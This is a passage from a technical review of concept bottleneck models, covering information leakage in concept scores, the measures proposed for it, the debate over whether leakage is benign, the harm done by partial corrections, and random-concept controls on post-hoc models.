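The amount of leakage also depends on engineering choices unrelated to the concepts. In a smaller example with points on a plane, the true values of three concepts gave 74.5% accuracy on the task. Predicted scores for the same concepts gave 95.9%, close to the 99.3% that a network reached from the points themselves. When Mahinpei and colleagues used the logistic function to restrict the scores to between 0 and 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%, although the concepts and data were the same.

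Leakage limits what one can conclude from an accurate bottleneck model. Suppose a model's "increased tremors" score predicts Parkinson's disease very well. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that this does not show that tremors and Parkinson's are associated in the data, because the prediction may come from other information in the score.

### Spare units, whitening and hard scores

If leakage occurs because the model has nowhere else to encode information that the named concepts omit, adding an unlabelled unit might reduce it. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on the majority task, adding a third unit to the model with two named concepts in the hope that it would encode the sign of z. Across repeated runs, the unlabelled unit predicted that sign with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and they concluded that it does not reliably learn the missing concept.

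The wide spread in the spare unit's AUC suggests that the unit often did track z, sometimes with the sign reversed. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because it means that the unit ranks the cases backwards. The scores for the named concepts are better evidence. With the spare unit, their AUC for the sign of z fell from about 0.75 to 0.68 and 0.69, compared with 0.64 and 0.66 in the model with all three concepts labelled. So the spare unit seems to have absorbed much of the extra leakage caused by the incomplete list of concepts. It did not reduce the leakage that occurs even with a complete list, and nobody can tell from the unit's name what it holds.

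Concept whitening adjusts a layer so that its dimensions are uncorrelated, then rotates it so that chosen dimensions line up with chosen concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to the task of recognising which of the digits 1 to 6 are below 4. They aligned two dimensions with "is a 1" and "is a 2" and left out "is a 3". The result passed the standard purity checks for this method, but Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each of the three concepts from any of the dimensions.

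One reason is that the purity checks reduce each dimension to a single number per image, while the rest of the network receives a whole grid of values, which can carry much more information. The other is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Let A be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let B be A squared. A and B have zero correlation, but anyone who knows A also knows B. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest penalising the mutual information between dimensions instead, at least when the concepts are independent. That would still allow one dimension to mix several unnamed concepts.

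The obvious remedy is to round every score to yes or no before passing it to the label predictor. This discards the distance from the boundary, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues tested a hard-score model that predicts concepts one after another, so that each can depend on the earlier ones. On MPI3D, a collection of artificial images, the task was to name an object's shape, and the concepts were its colour, its size, the camera height and the background colour. A standard bottleneck model was 99.9% accurate, while the hard-score model was 24.2% accurate. Three quarters of the standard model's accuracy seems to have come from information about shape, or clues to it, inside scores with names like "colour". On CUB, where the concepts are more informative, the drop was small, from 77.6% to 75.5%.

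Researchers disagree about whether hard scores eliminate leakage. Parisini and colleagues treat them as free of leakage by construction, provided that the label predictor trains on true concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues object that leakage may persist in any form of score, and cite the 78.3% achieved with a hundred random yes-or-no concepts. The disagreement is partly about definitions. The true values of those random concepts already contain information about odd and even, so nothing has leaked by Parisini and colleagues' definition. The result instead illustrates Wang and Paschke's warning that enough irrelevant concepts can support accurate predictions.

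Hard scores can also leak in the stricter sense, through their mistakes. If a detector for "is a 4" gives false positives mainly on 9s, then a positive is evidence of an odd digit. A label predictor can learn to exploit this pattern if it is trained on the detector's outputs, but not if it is trained only on true concepts.

### The whole concept and nothing else

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the concept loss, which does not penalise a score for carrying extra information. Training makes the score a sufficient summary of the concept, in the statistical sense. Their minimal concept bottleneck model aims to make the summary minimal as well, so that it contains only information about the concept.

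Write Z for a concept's score, C for the concept and X for the image. The unwanted part is I(Z; X | C), the information that the score gives about the image once the concept's value is known. One can write it as an average over images and their concept values:

I(Z; X | C) = average of KL( p(z | x) ‖ p(z | c) ).

Here p(z | x) is the distribution of the score for one image, and p(z | c) is its distribution over all images with the same concept value. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. So the leakage is zero exactly when every image with black wings has the same distribution of "black wing" scores.

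The second distribution is hard to compute, because it depends on every image with that concept value. Almudévar and colleagues replace it with a simple distribution q(z | c) of their own choosing. The replacement can only make the average larger, by the average divergence between p(z | c) and q(z | c), which is never negative. The new quantity is therefore an upper limit on the leakage, and pushing it down limits the leakage as well. If both distributions are bell curves of fixed width, the divergence reduces to the squared distance between their centres, apart from constants. The training objective becomes

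L_Y + β L_C + γ Σ (z − m(c))²,

with one squared term per concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the target m(c) is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

If two crows with black wings would otherwise have scores of 2.2 and 4.1, the penalty pulls both towards 3. The method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, which masks most of the small differences that remain. Because the targets are fixed, a user who corrects a concept can insert 3 or −3 instead of using the percentile rule that Almudévar and colleagues criticise.

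The test of the method left some image properties off the concept list and measured how much the scores revealed about them. The leakage figures below give the share of uncertainty about the omitted properties that the scores removed beyond what the listed concepts already explain. The minimal models are those with the strongest penalty.

| Images | Leakage, standard | Leakage, minimal | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, minimal |
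|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (artificial) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (artificial) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the artificial images, the penalty worked as intended. The minimal and hard-score models also had similar accuracy, 24.2% and 29.7%, which suggests that both methods left little in the scores beyond the concepts. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy should not count against the method, since it came from information outside the concepts. That is fair if the purpose is to explain the answers, but a user who mainly needs correct answers may disagree.

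The results on photographs are much weaker. On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty removed only about a twentieth of the leakage and lowered accuracy by three points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for highly varied images. Concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB.

A further test supports their diagnosis. In the artificial images, they also omitted a property that was irrelevant to the task, such as the object's orientation in Shapes3D. Keeping information about it could not improve the answers, yet the standard models' scores removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about it on MPI3D and 20.6% on Shapes3D. The penalty reduced both figures to zero at every strength tested. Some leakage evidently occurs simply because nothing removes it, even when it doesn't improve the answers.

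### Putting a number on leakage

Parisini and colleagues turned their definitions into scores. For concept i, with true value cᵢ and predicted value ĉᵢ, task leakage is

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ] / H(y) ).

Dividing by H(y), the uncertainty about the label, keeps the result between 0 and 1. The inter-concept leakage (ICL) score applies the same comparison to each pair of concepts. Averaging over concepts and pairs gives scores for the whole model.

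In the majority task, for example, the label has one bit of uncertainty. If x is positive, the label is yes three times out of four, so the true concept supplies 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. If the predicted score for the same concept allowed a correct guess nine times out of ten, it would supply 0.53 bits, and the task leakage would be 0.53 − 0.19 = 0.34 bits.

Ordinary accuracy may not reveal such differences. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on artificial pictures of coloured objects, one with ten times as much weight on the concepts as the other. Both had concept and label accuracies of 1.000. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with true values, the model with the larger weight did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of that level. The label predictor in the lower-weight model had come to depend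 on details of the predicted scores that the true values lack, and both leakage measures were higher for that model.

Across eight datasets, the correlation between task leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49, on images of skin lesions, to 0.84. Inter-concept leakage usually correlated less strongly with it. An earlier measure, which trains small networks to predict each concept from the scores of the others, did worse on most datasets and was well above zero even for hard-score models. However, the shortfall is an imperfect guide to leakage. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model can respond well to corrections and still leak.

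They also used the measures to find out what makes leakage worse:

- **Weak concept training.** Leakage fell as the weight λ on the concept loss rose, but it levelled off above zero. At very high values, the models sometimes failed to learn the task, and leakage could rise again.
- **Roomy scores.** Models that passed on unbounded logits leaked more than models that passed on probabilities, even at their best settings.
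- **A short list.** Removing a large part of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **A label predictor that is too simple.** When the label depended on combinations of concepts that a linear layer cannot compute, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the scores came to include the missing combinations.

The last result is a problem for anyone who chooses a linear layer because its weights are simple to inspect, since the concept scores those weights multiply become harder to interpret.

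Concept embedding models, which give each concept a whole vector, have the most room for leakage. On MPI3D, Almudévar and colleagues found that these vectors contained more information about the omitted property than the activations of a network trained without any concepts, 43.2% against 35.0%. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger concept training, which reduces leakage in ordinary bottleneck models, increased the information each vector contained about other concepts. On two datasets they also found what they call alignment leakage, in which the vector for a concept's correct value predicts the label better than the vector for its incorrect value. Correcting a concept selects the correct vector, so it can improve the answer partly by bringing in this extra information about the label.

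The measures can miss a score that tracks the wrong concept. In the majority task, a score named "x is positive" that in fact tracked the sign of z would give 0.19 bits about the label, exactly as much as the true concept would, so its task leakage would be zero. A check of concept accuracy would catch a complete swap like this, but a score that lost a little of its own concept and gained a little of another might pass both tests.

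Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure that avoids this problem. They ask how much the predicted concepts add about the label once all the true concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

With x and y on the list, the true concepts leave half a bit of uncertainty about the label. The impostor score removes all of it, so the measured leakage is half a bit. Because the measure is computed from all the scores together, it can also detect information spread over several of them.

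To estimate the measure, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts, then compare how well they predict the label. They tested it mainly on synthetic data, where they could set the leakage in advance. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, most dependably with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Some estimates were negative, though the real quantity cannot be, so small values need caution. Like the scores of Parisini and colleagues, the measure also requires true concept labels, which are usually unavailable for models that take their concepts from CLIP.

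### Clean scores that the answer does not use

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found a model that nearly eliminates leakage, but in an unhelpful way. Their benchmark consists of drawings of fictional robots of two types. The concepts are body parts, such as a round head or antennae, and the researchers know the rule that links the parts to the type.

They computed the two scores of Parisini and colleagues for four designs: the standard bottleneck model, the concept embedding model, a probabilistic model that represents each concept by a distribution over vectors, and an energy-based model that learns how well images, concepts and labels fit together.

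They also tried an unusual intervention, replacing each model's concept scores with the same scores rounded to yes or no, rather than with the correct values. Rounding does not change which concepts a model predicts, so it should not affect a model that relies only on whether its concepts are present. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received the intervention.

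| Model | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Change with its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 |

The energy-based model has by far the lowest leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that it predicts the robot's type from the image, not from its concepts, until somebody intervenes. Extra information in the concept scores would not help, because the prediction doesn't depend on them. After an intervention, the model has to predict from its concepts instead, and its accuracy drops.

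The standard model's scores contain extra information, but its label predictor was trained on true yes-or-no values, and rounding the scores did not change its accuracy. The leakage figures come from a single training run, so their exact sizes mean little, but the contrast between the two models does not depend on them. The leakage measures cover only what the scores contain, and a separate test is needed to find out whether the label predictor uses the extra information.

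## Whether leakage does harm

Researchers who want to eliminate leakage usually give one of three reasons. The first is that correcting a leaky score has unpredictable effects, because the correction also overwrites the extra information in the score. The second is that users can no longer tell from the scores why the model gave its answer. The third is safety, since the extra information may be a shortcut, such as the background of a photograph, that stops working when conditions change.

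Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that the evidence on correction and interpretability is inconclusive, and that useful models often need some leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the safety worry as legitimate but does not test it, on the ground that all neural networks can learn shortcuts. They can, but the bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues performed better than a standard network when the backgrounds of bird photographs changed. Unnamed units that can carry any information could also carry information about the background, and this advantage might then disappear. The bird experiments in this debate use training and test photographs from the same collection, so they do not answer the safety question.

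### Why an accurate model might need to leak

The argument for leakage starts from incomplete lists of concepts, which make a strict bottleneck less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such lists normal, since nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Even when a language model suggests the concepts, bottleneck models tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which Espinosa Zarlenga takes as a sign that these lists are incomplete too. An accurate model therefore has to get the missing information from the image in some other way.

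It then matters where the model stores that information. In the cancer example, correcting the "tumour grade" score also erased the signs of spread. If separate unnamed units held those signs, a doctor could correct the grade without erasing them.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Take a hybrid model, with unnamed units R beside its concept scores Ĉ. The first condition, sufficiency, is

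I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

To someone who already knows the true concepts C, the unnamed units should reveal as much about the answer Y as the whole image X does. The other condition is localisation:

I(Y; Ĉᵢ | R, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ).

Here Ĉ₋ᵢ means all the scores except the one for concept i. The score for concept i should add as much information about the answer, beyond everything else in the model, as the true concept adds beyond the other true concepts.

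In Mahinpei and colleagues' majority task, the answer is yes if at least two of x, y and z are positive. Only x and y have names. An unnamed unit that records the sign of z makes the model sufficient. If the unnamed units also recorded the sign of x, the score for x would add no information and localisation would fail. Correcting that score might then have no effect, because the label predictor could still get the sign of x from the unnamed units.

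The localisation formula is imperfect, though, because its two sides can differ even for an ideal model. Suppose that the scores for x and y are exactly right and the unnamed unit records only z. Learning x then removes half a bit of uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows y and z, but 0.31 bits for someone who knows only y, because x is more informative once z is known.

Both conditions are hard to measure in a real network, so Espinosa Zarlenga trains with something simpler. Replace every concept score with its true value, leave the unnamed units r as they are, and compute the task loss:

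L_int = average of L_Y(f(c, r), y).

Training adds this loss, with a chosen weight, to the usual ones. In a plain bottleneck model, it is the loss that independent training uses to fit the label predictor. In a hybrid, the label predictor already has the true concepts, so the unnamed units can help only by supplying what the concepts lack. If the label predictor can make full use of its inputs, the lowest loss it can reach is

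H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The data fix H(Y | C), so lowering the loss raises I(Y; R | C), the quantity in the sufficiency condition.

This derivation assumes that each correction affects only the part of the model that represents its concept. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that this localisation comes as a by-product, because networks tend to learn simple solutions. Reading a concept from the score that the correction sets is simpler than encoding the concept again elsewhere.

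### A test with 22 bird concepts

To create an incomplete list, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly chose 7 of the 28 groups of attributes in CUB, which left 22 concepts. Some leaky models still improved when their concepts were corrected, including hybrids with few unnamed units and concept embedding models trained with random corrections. Others did not improve, including a hybrid with 500 unnamed units and concept embedding models trained without random corrections. Adding L_int to the training of these models made them respond well to corrections.

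Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in their own hybrid model, described in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. With 20 unnamed units, the model responded to corrections whether or not training included L_int. With 500, corrections barely changed its accuracy unless training included L_int. Leakage alone therefore does not make corrections useless, but a large unnamed channel can if nothing in training encourages the model to use the concepts.

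A model can also encode the missing information but make little use of it, as the concept embedding model did when Skirzyński and colleagues left a known concept off the list in their robot benchmark. Their probabilistic model failed differently. It represents "present" and "absent" with two learned vectors, which were nearly identical for a concept that its detector could not recognise, so a correction changed almost nothing.

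Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the nearly leak-free baseline, an independently trained bottleneck model, with the hybrid that had 500 unnamed units and was trained with L_int. The hybrid identified 73.31% of the birds correctly, and the baseline 47.61%. They detected the named concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.937 for the hybrid and 0.939 for the baseline.

The missing concepts may not explain the whole gap of 26 percentage points. Marcou and colleagues provide a check, because they also fitted a linear classifier to the true values of an incomplete list of concepts, using 22 of 112 for birds and 9 of 85 for AwA2, a collection of animal photographs.

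| Basis of the prediction | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Predicted concepts, hard scores | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Predicted concepts and 20 unnamed units | 68.2% | 91.8% |

The animal results support the case for leakage. A linear classifier given the true values of the nine concepts is right only 76.2% of the time, and the model with unnamed units does far better. For birds, the true values of the 22 concepts are enough for 84.9% accuracy, more than any of the networks achieved. The hard-score model fell short mainly because it predicted concepts incorrectly. With all 112 concepts it reached 69.6%, probably because having more concepts gives more chances to make up for a mistake.

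The 84.9% figure is generous because CUB's voted labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph. Even so, the unnamed units in the bird test seem to compensate more for poor concept detection than for missing concepts. They are useful either way, but the test is weaker evidence about incomplete concept lists than it first appears.

Espinosa Zarlenga also trained a network without a concept loss, so nothing directly penalised a neuron for failing to predict its concept. The method picked 22 neurons in a late layer, assigned one to each concept and trained the network with L_int. The network received true concept values only when they replaced those neurons' activations. It still became more accurate when a user corrected these neurons, and the neurons' own activations predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

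This supports the idea that L_int encourages localisation. It also shows that a model can be correctable even when its scores measure their concepts only moderately well, since 0.81 is well below the 0.94 of the models trained on concept labels.

### What the five largest weights leave out

The hybrid and the baseline both compute their answers with a linear layer, so the weights they give the concepts can be compared. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. The average was 4.31 out of 5. Two baseline models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, which is not significantly different. A hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the baseline.

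The hybrid's layer has 522 inputs, so five chosen at random would share, on average, about 0.05 inputs with the baseline's five. The result is good evidence that the two models weigh the named concepts in a similar way. One might expect this from the training, because L_int fits the hybrid's label predictor to true concept values, as independent training does for the baseline.

The overlap is weaker evidence of where the hybrid's answers come from, because it leaves out the sizes of the weights and everything below the top five. Suppose five named concepts are present, each with a weight of 2, and 500 unnamed units each have a weight of 0.1 and an activation of 1. The named concepts then add 10 to the species' score and the unnamed units add 50, yet the top five are all named. Even a single unnamed unit with a small weight can add a lot to the score, because its activation is not capped at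 1 as concept scores in this model are.

The unnamed units seem to contribute a lot to the hybrid's accuracy. The hybrid detects concepts no better than the baseline but correctly identifies the bird in 26 percentage points more of the photographs, so something other than better concept detection corrects the answer for at least a quarter of them.

Debot and Marra's test of how much a model depends on its unnamed channel would measure this directly. They also examined the weights of a linear hybrid that judges whether a celebrity looks young. When they trained it only for accuracy, many of the ten largest weights belonged to unnamed units. When they penalised dependence on those units, the largest weights shifted to concepts such as grey hair, and named concepts received much more of the total weight. They point out that a model may respond well to corrections while its unnamed channel still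 carries a lot of information about the task.

### How a true correction can mislead

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, prove that sufficiency and localisation do not guarantee that corrections help. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors, so the paper is partly a revision of the earlier argument. They define the harm of correcting a set S of concepts as the resulting rise in the average loss:

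harm(S) = loss after correcting S − loss with no corrections.

A negative value means that the correction helped. The theorem shows that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm, even in a model that satisfies localisation exactly and misses sufficiency by an arbitrarily small amount.

A car repair bill illustrates the construction. A cracked light adds 1 to the bill and a broken engine adds 10. Each fault occurs in half of all cars, independently of the other. "Cracked light" is the only named concept, and its detector is wrong for one car in 100. A single unnamed unit records whether the engine's state matches the predicted state of the light. It is 0 if both are sound or both are damaged, and 1 otherwise. The label predictor computes the engine's state from this unit and the detector's score for the light.

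A car with a cracked light and a sound engine should cost 1 to repair. If the detector misses the crack, the light's score is 0, and the unnamed unit is also 0 because both parts appear sound. The model then predicts a bill of 0, which is too low by 1. If a mechanic correctly changes the light's score to 1, the unnamed unit still indicates that the two parts match, so a cracked light now implies a broken engine. The predicted bill rises to 11, and the error grows from 1 to 10.

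Averaged over all cars, the squared error rises from 0.01 × 1² = 0.01 to 0.01 × 10² = 1. If a broken engine cost 1,000 instead of 10, the error would rise to 10,000. Localisation holds exactly in both cases, and the unnamed unit supplies 0.92 bits of the one bit that full sufficiency requires. A more accurate detector would bring that figure closer to one bit, but a more expensive engine could always keep the harm large.

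The harm is unlimited only because the bill can be any size. The correction worsens the prediction only for the one car in 100 whose bill was already wrong, so the proportion of wrong answers does not change. Espinosa Zarlenga had also warned that no property of the scores and unnamed units alone can ensure that corrections are useful, because the label predictor may use them badly.

Training with L_int would also discourage this particular model, because the squared error after correction would fall from 1 to 0 if the unnamed unit recorded whether the engine was broken. So the theorem shows that the two conditions are not a guarantee, but not that training on corrected concepts fails.

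The repair model fails because its unnamed unit stays fixed when the light's score changes. Marcou and colleagues designed their hybrid to avoid this. It treats the concept scores and unnamed units as jointly Gaussian, with covariances that it learns for each image. Correcting a concept's logit from its predicted mean μ to a new value z shifts the expected value of an unnamed unit by

(covariance ÷ variance of the concept's logit) × (z − μ).

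With a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, raising the logit by 2 raises the unit by 1. On the 22 bird concepts, full correction brought the model's accuracy above 90%. But if the learned covariance is close to zero, the unnamed units hardly move and the original problem remains.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

L_int covers full correction, in which a user corrects every concept on the list. A user facing 50 concepts is more likely to check only a few, which is partial correction. The label predictor then receives a mixture of true and predicted values that may never have occurred in training.

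Verghese and colleagues tested partial correction on CUB with 80 lists of 50 concepts. They used hybrids with 32 unnamed units and the original labels for each photograph, not the voted ones. Fifty concepts allow 2⁵⁰ sets of corrections, too many to try, so the team sampled 512 orders in which to correct the concepts and measured the harm along each. The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right species.

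Full correction raised the average loss by 0.0198 without L_int and lowered it by 0.0019 with L_int. Even with L_int, partial corrections could do harm. The largest rise in loss found along the sampled orders of correction averaged 0.0054, and in 91.2% of these orders the result was at some point worse than with no corrections.

The 91.2% counts any rise above 0.00000001, so it doesn't show that much harm was done. A rise of 0.0054 typically lowers the probability of the right species by only about half a per cent of its value. These are averages over all the test photographs, so the effects on individual birds can be larger, but they don't suggest that partial correction is usually dangerous on this task.

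To reduce partial harm, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic objective, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

If correcting "black wing" raises the loss on a photograph from 0.70 to 0.73, the penalty is 0.03. The penalty is zero if the loss falls. Training samples these steps at random. The penalty can change the unnamed units and the label predictor but not the concept scores, so the model cannot reduce it by making the concept predictions worse.

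Adding this objective to L_int cut the largest partial harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004 and the share of orders with any harm from 91.2% to 51.4%. Accuracy barely changed, at 78.1% compared with 78.2%. Harm was greater for lists that left more of the species unexplained, so an incomplete list makes corrections riskier as well as making leakage more useful.

### When less harm means less help

Harm is measured relative to a model's own performance before correction, so it can fall without corrections becoming more useful. A model whose predictions don't change after corrections shows no harm, and a model with worse initial predictions may show less. For example, if a correction raises one model's loss from 0.70 to 0.71 while another's stays at 0.72, the second model shows no harm, but its loss is higher both before and after the correction.

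*When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) repeated the bird experiment with 80 newly generated lists and found a similar reduction in harm. But the monotonic objective also produced a higher loss on all 80 lists, and almost all of the difference was present before any correction. After an adjustment for overconfidence, the loss was about 0.005 higher, slightly more than the reduction in harm.

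Lai and colleagues separated the starting point from the response by fixing the initial predictions and training only how the answer changes after a correction. They measured harm by averaging the increases in loss and benefit by averaging the decreases. On single corrections, the models trained with the monotonic objective showed 8.5% of the harm and 9.3% of the benefit of those trained without it. When the researchers rescaled the responses of both kinds of model to produce equal harm on the training data, the two kinds also had nearly equal average benefit and loss on new photographs. On this measure, the objective had mainly made the models less responsive.

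This may be because the penalty applies to each photograph separately. A correction that helps nine birds and hurts one may lower the average loss but still incurs a penalty for the one it hurts. Lai and colleagues found that 83% of the penalty remaining on the training images came from steps that lowered the average loss. With a weight of 3 instead of 100, the objective had a better balance, achieving 28% of the harm reduction without raising the loss after partial corrections.

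They found a similar problem with a different training objective on breast ultrasound images, where the concepts are features such as a lesion's shape and margin. Training against the most damaging set of corrections, instead of the average set, reduced harm in all 21 comparisons made from the same starting predictions, but it reduced benefit by more. On one collection of images, harm fell by 0.039 and benefit by 0.073. These models detected the concepts poorly, and better detectors might change the balance between harm and benefit.

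### Correctable is not the same as explained

Espinosa Zarlenga has shown that a very leaky model can respond well to correction if its training includes corrected concepts. Verghese and colleagues have shown that a good result after full correction doesn't rule out harm when only some concepts have been corrected, although the harm they measured on bird data was small. All these experiments used stored labels as the corrections, so they don't show how well people would do at correcting a model.

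Concept embedding models respond well to corrections, but some of their accuracy comes from information that their displayed scores do not contain, so the named concepts may not fully explain an uncorrected answer. Saralajew and colleagues tested how much of a model's accuracy a linear classifier could recover from the scores that users see. The model identified 76.9% of CUB birds, while the classifier identified 69.7%. When they trained the model on each photograph's original labels, the gap widened, with the model at 67.5% and the classifier at 52.2%. Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be benign, but they want researchers to identify its source before crediting the concepts with the accuracy.

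Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, which is fair, and that even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. The second point confuses the model's prediction with the correct answer. An incomplete list makes a leak-free model less accurate, but the model's concept scores still explain its predictions, including the wrong ones.

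In the repair bill example, suppose that the unnamed unit records directly whether the engine is broken. The model is then almost always right, and correcting a wrong reading of the light always improves its prediction. It predicts a bill of 10 for a car with a sound light and a broken engine, but the only concept it displays is "no cracked light", which explains none of that amount. The best a strict bottleneck could do using only the light is to predict 5 for a sound light and 6 for a cracked one. The light would fully explain these predictions, but each would be wrong by 5.

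## What a concept's name guarantees

The people who build a concept model name its units, but the names don't affect the model's calculations. If they swapped the names "striped wing" and "long beak", every prediction would stay the same. Whether the unit called "striped wing" measures striped wings therefore depends on other facts about the model.

For the name "striped wings" to be accurate, the score has to predict the label on new photographs, including those where stripes appear without the features that usually accompany them, such as a streaked breast. The classifier also has to use the score roughly as a birder would, as evidence for species that have striped wings. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a network can get CUB's voted wing labels right by recognising the species instead of the stripes.

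High accuracy on the final task guarantees none of this, as models with deliberately meaningless concepts show.

### Random concepts

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions of a post-hoc bottleneck model with random ones. They drew each direction's entries from a normal distribution, scaled the direction to length one and froze it. They then trained only the final linear classifier, with a penalty that favours using few concepts.

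They ran this control on CUB, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on Elements, a set of artificial pictures of objects that vary in shape, colour and texture. For comparison, they built ordinary post-hoc models with concepts taken from an image collection labelled with concepts, a database of everyday knowledge, or a list written by GPT-3.5. The source determined the number of concepts, K. As K grew, the accuracy of the random bottleneck approached that of the network without a bottleneck. At equal K, the learned concepts were only marginally more accurate than the random ones.

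Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, had found much the same with words. They made phrases of one to five random English words, had CLIP score each bird photograph against them, and trained a linear classifier on the scores. With 512 random phrases, the classifier was as accurate as one that used attributes written by GPT-3. It was still competitive with 256 phrases, but its accuracy fell sharply with 64.

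A small example shows how meaningless scores can work so well. Suppose a layer has three neurons whose activations are always (u, v, u + v), where u is the amount of blue plumage and v is the length of the beak. There are three numbers, but only two of them can vary freely. Now take two arbitrary directions, (2, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The scores along them are

s₁ = 2u + v + (u + v) = 3u + 2v

s₂ = u + (u + v) = 2u + v.

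Neither is a quantity that a birder would name, but together they give back both of the originals:

u = 2s₂ − s₁ and v = 2s₁ − 3s₂.

If the original network scored a species as 5u − v, a linear classifier can compute the same score as 13s₂ − 7s₁. If someone named s₁ "striped wing" and s₂ "red belly", the model would be as accurate as before, but its explanation for every answer would be false.

Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the activations lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, K random directions almost certainly preserve them exactly as long as K is at least m. Real activations lie at best near a curved surface, and preserving them takes more directions, but the number needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension and only logarithmically with the number of neurons. This would explain why Yan and colleagues' random phrases did well when there were 512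 of them and badly when there were 64.

Learned concepts may still be meaningful despite the result of the control. A learned direction for "striped", for example, may track stripes very well. But the accuracy cannot be evidence that it does, because the accuracy would be about the same if the direction did not track stripes.

### Applying the correct rule

On Elements, the true concepts of every picture are known, and so is the rule that turns them into a class. For example, an object that is red, striped and square belongs to the class "red striped square". Schmalwasser and colleagues could therefore test the scores more directly by replacing the trained classifier with this rule, which should give the right class if each score measures the concept it is named after.

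| Labels used to train the concepts | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained classifier | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, 25% random noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True labels on very different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| DINOv3's scores | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CLIP's scores | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO's detections | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

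There are 36 classes, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.03. The trained classifier has learned to use whatever information the scores contain, so it is nearly perfect in every row, including the last, where the correct rule hardly beats guessing.

The last row also shows that concept accuracy can be misleading. Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for objects described in words, rarely found the concepts in these flat shapes on white backgrounds, which look nothing like the photographs it was trained on. As with CUB's mostly absent attributes, a detector that keeps marking concepts absent can still score well on concept accuracy, but applying the rule requires identifying which concepts are present.

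Random mistakes in the labels did little damage, because they largely cancel out during training. Systematic ones do not. Suppose a labelling model marks "boat" wherever it sees water. Its errors then rise and fall with the network's activations for water, and the direction that training finds for "boat" will partly be a direction for water. In symbols, let δ be the error in the label for one concept and fⱼ the activation of neuron j. Wrong labels leave the learned direction correct if

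average of δ · fⱼ = 0 for every neuron j.

Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labelling models by the correlation between their errors and the activations, but there is some reason to doubt that ranking. Grounding DINO ranked best, with the lowest correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), yet its concepts were the worst of the three under the correct rule. The differences in correlation are small, and under the theory the size of the errors matters as well as their pattern.

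### What CLIP recognises in a bird

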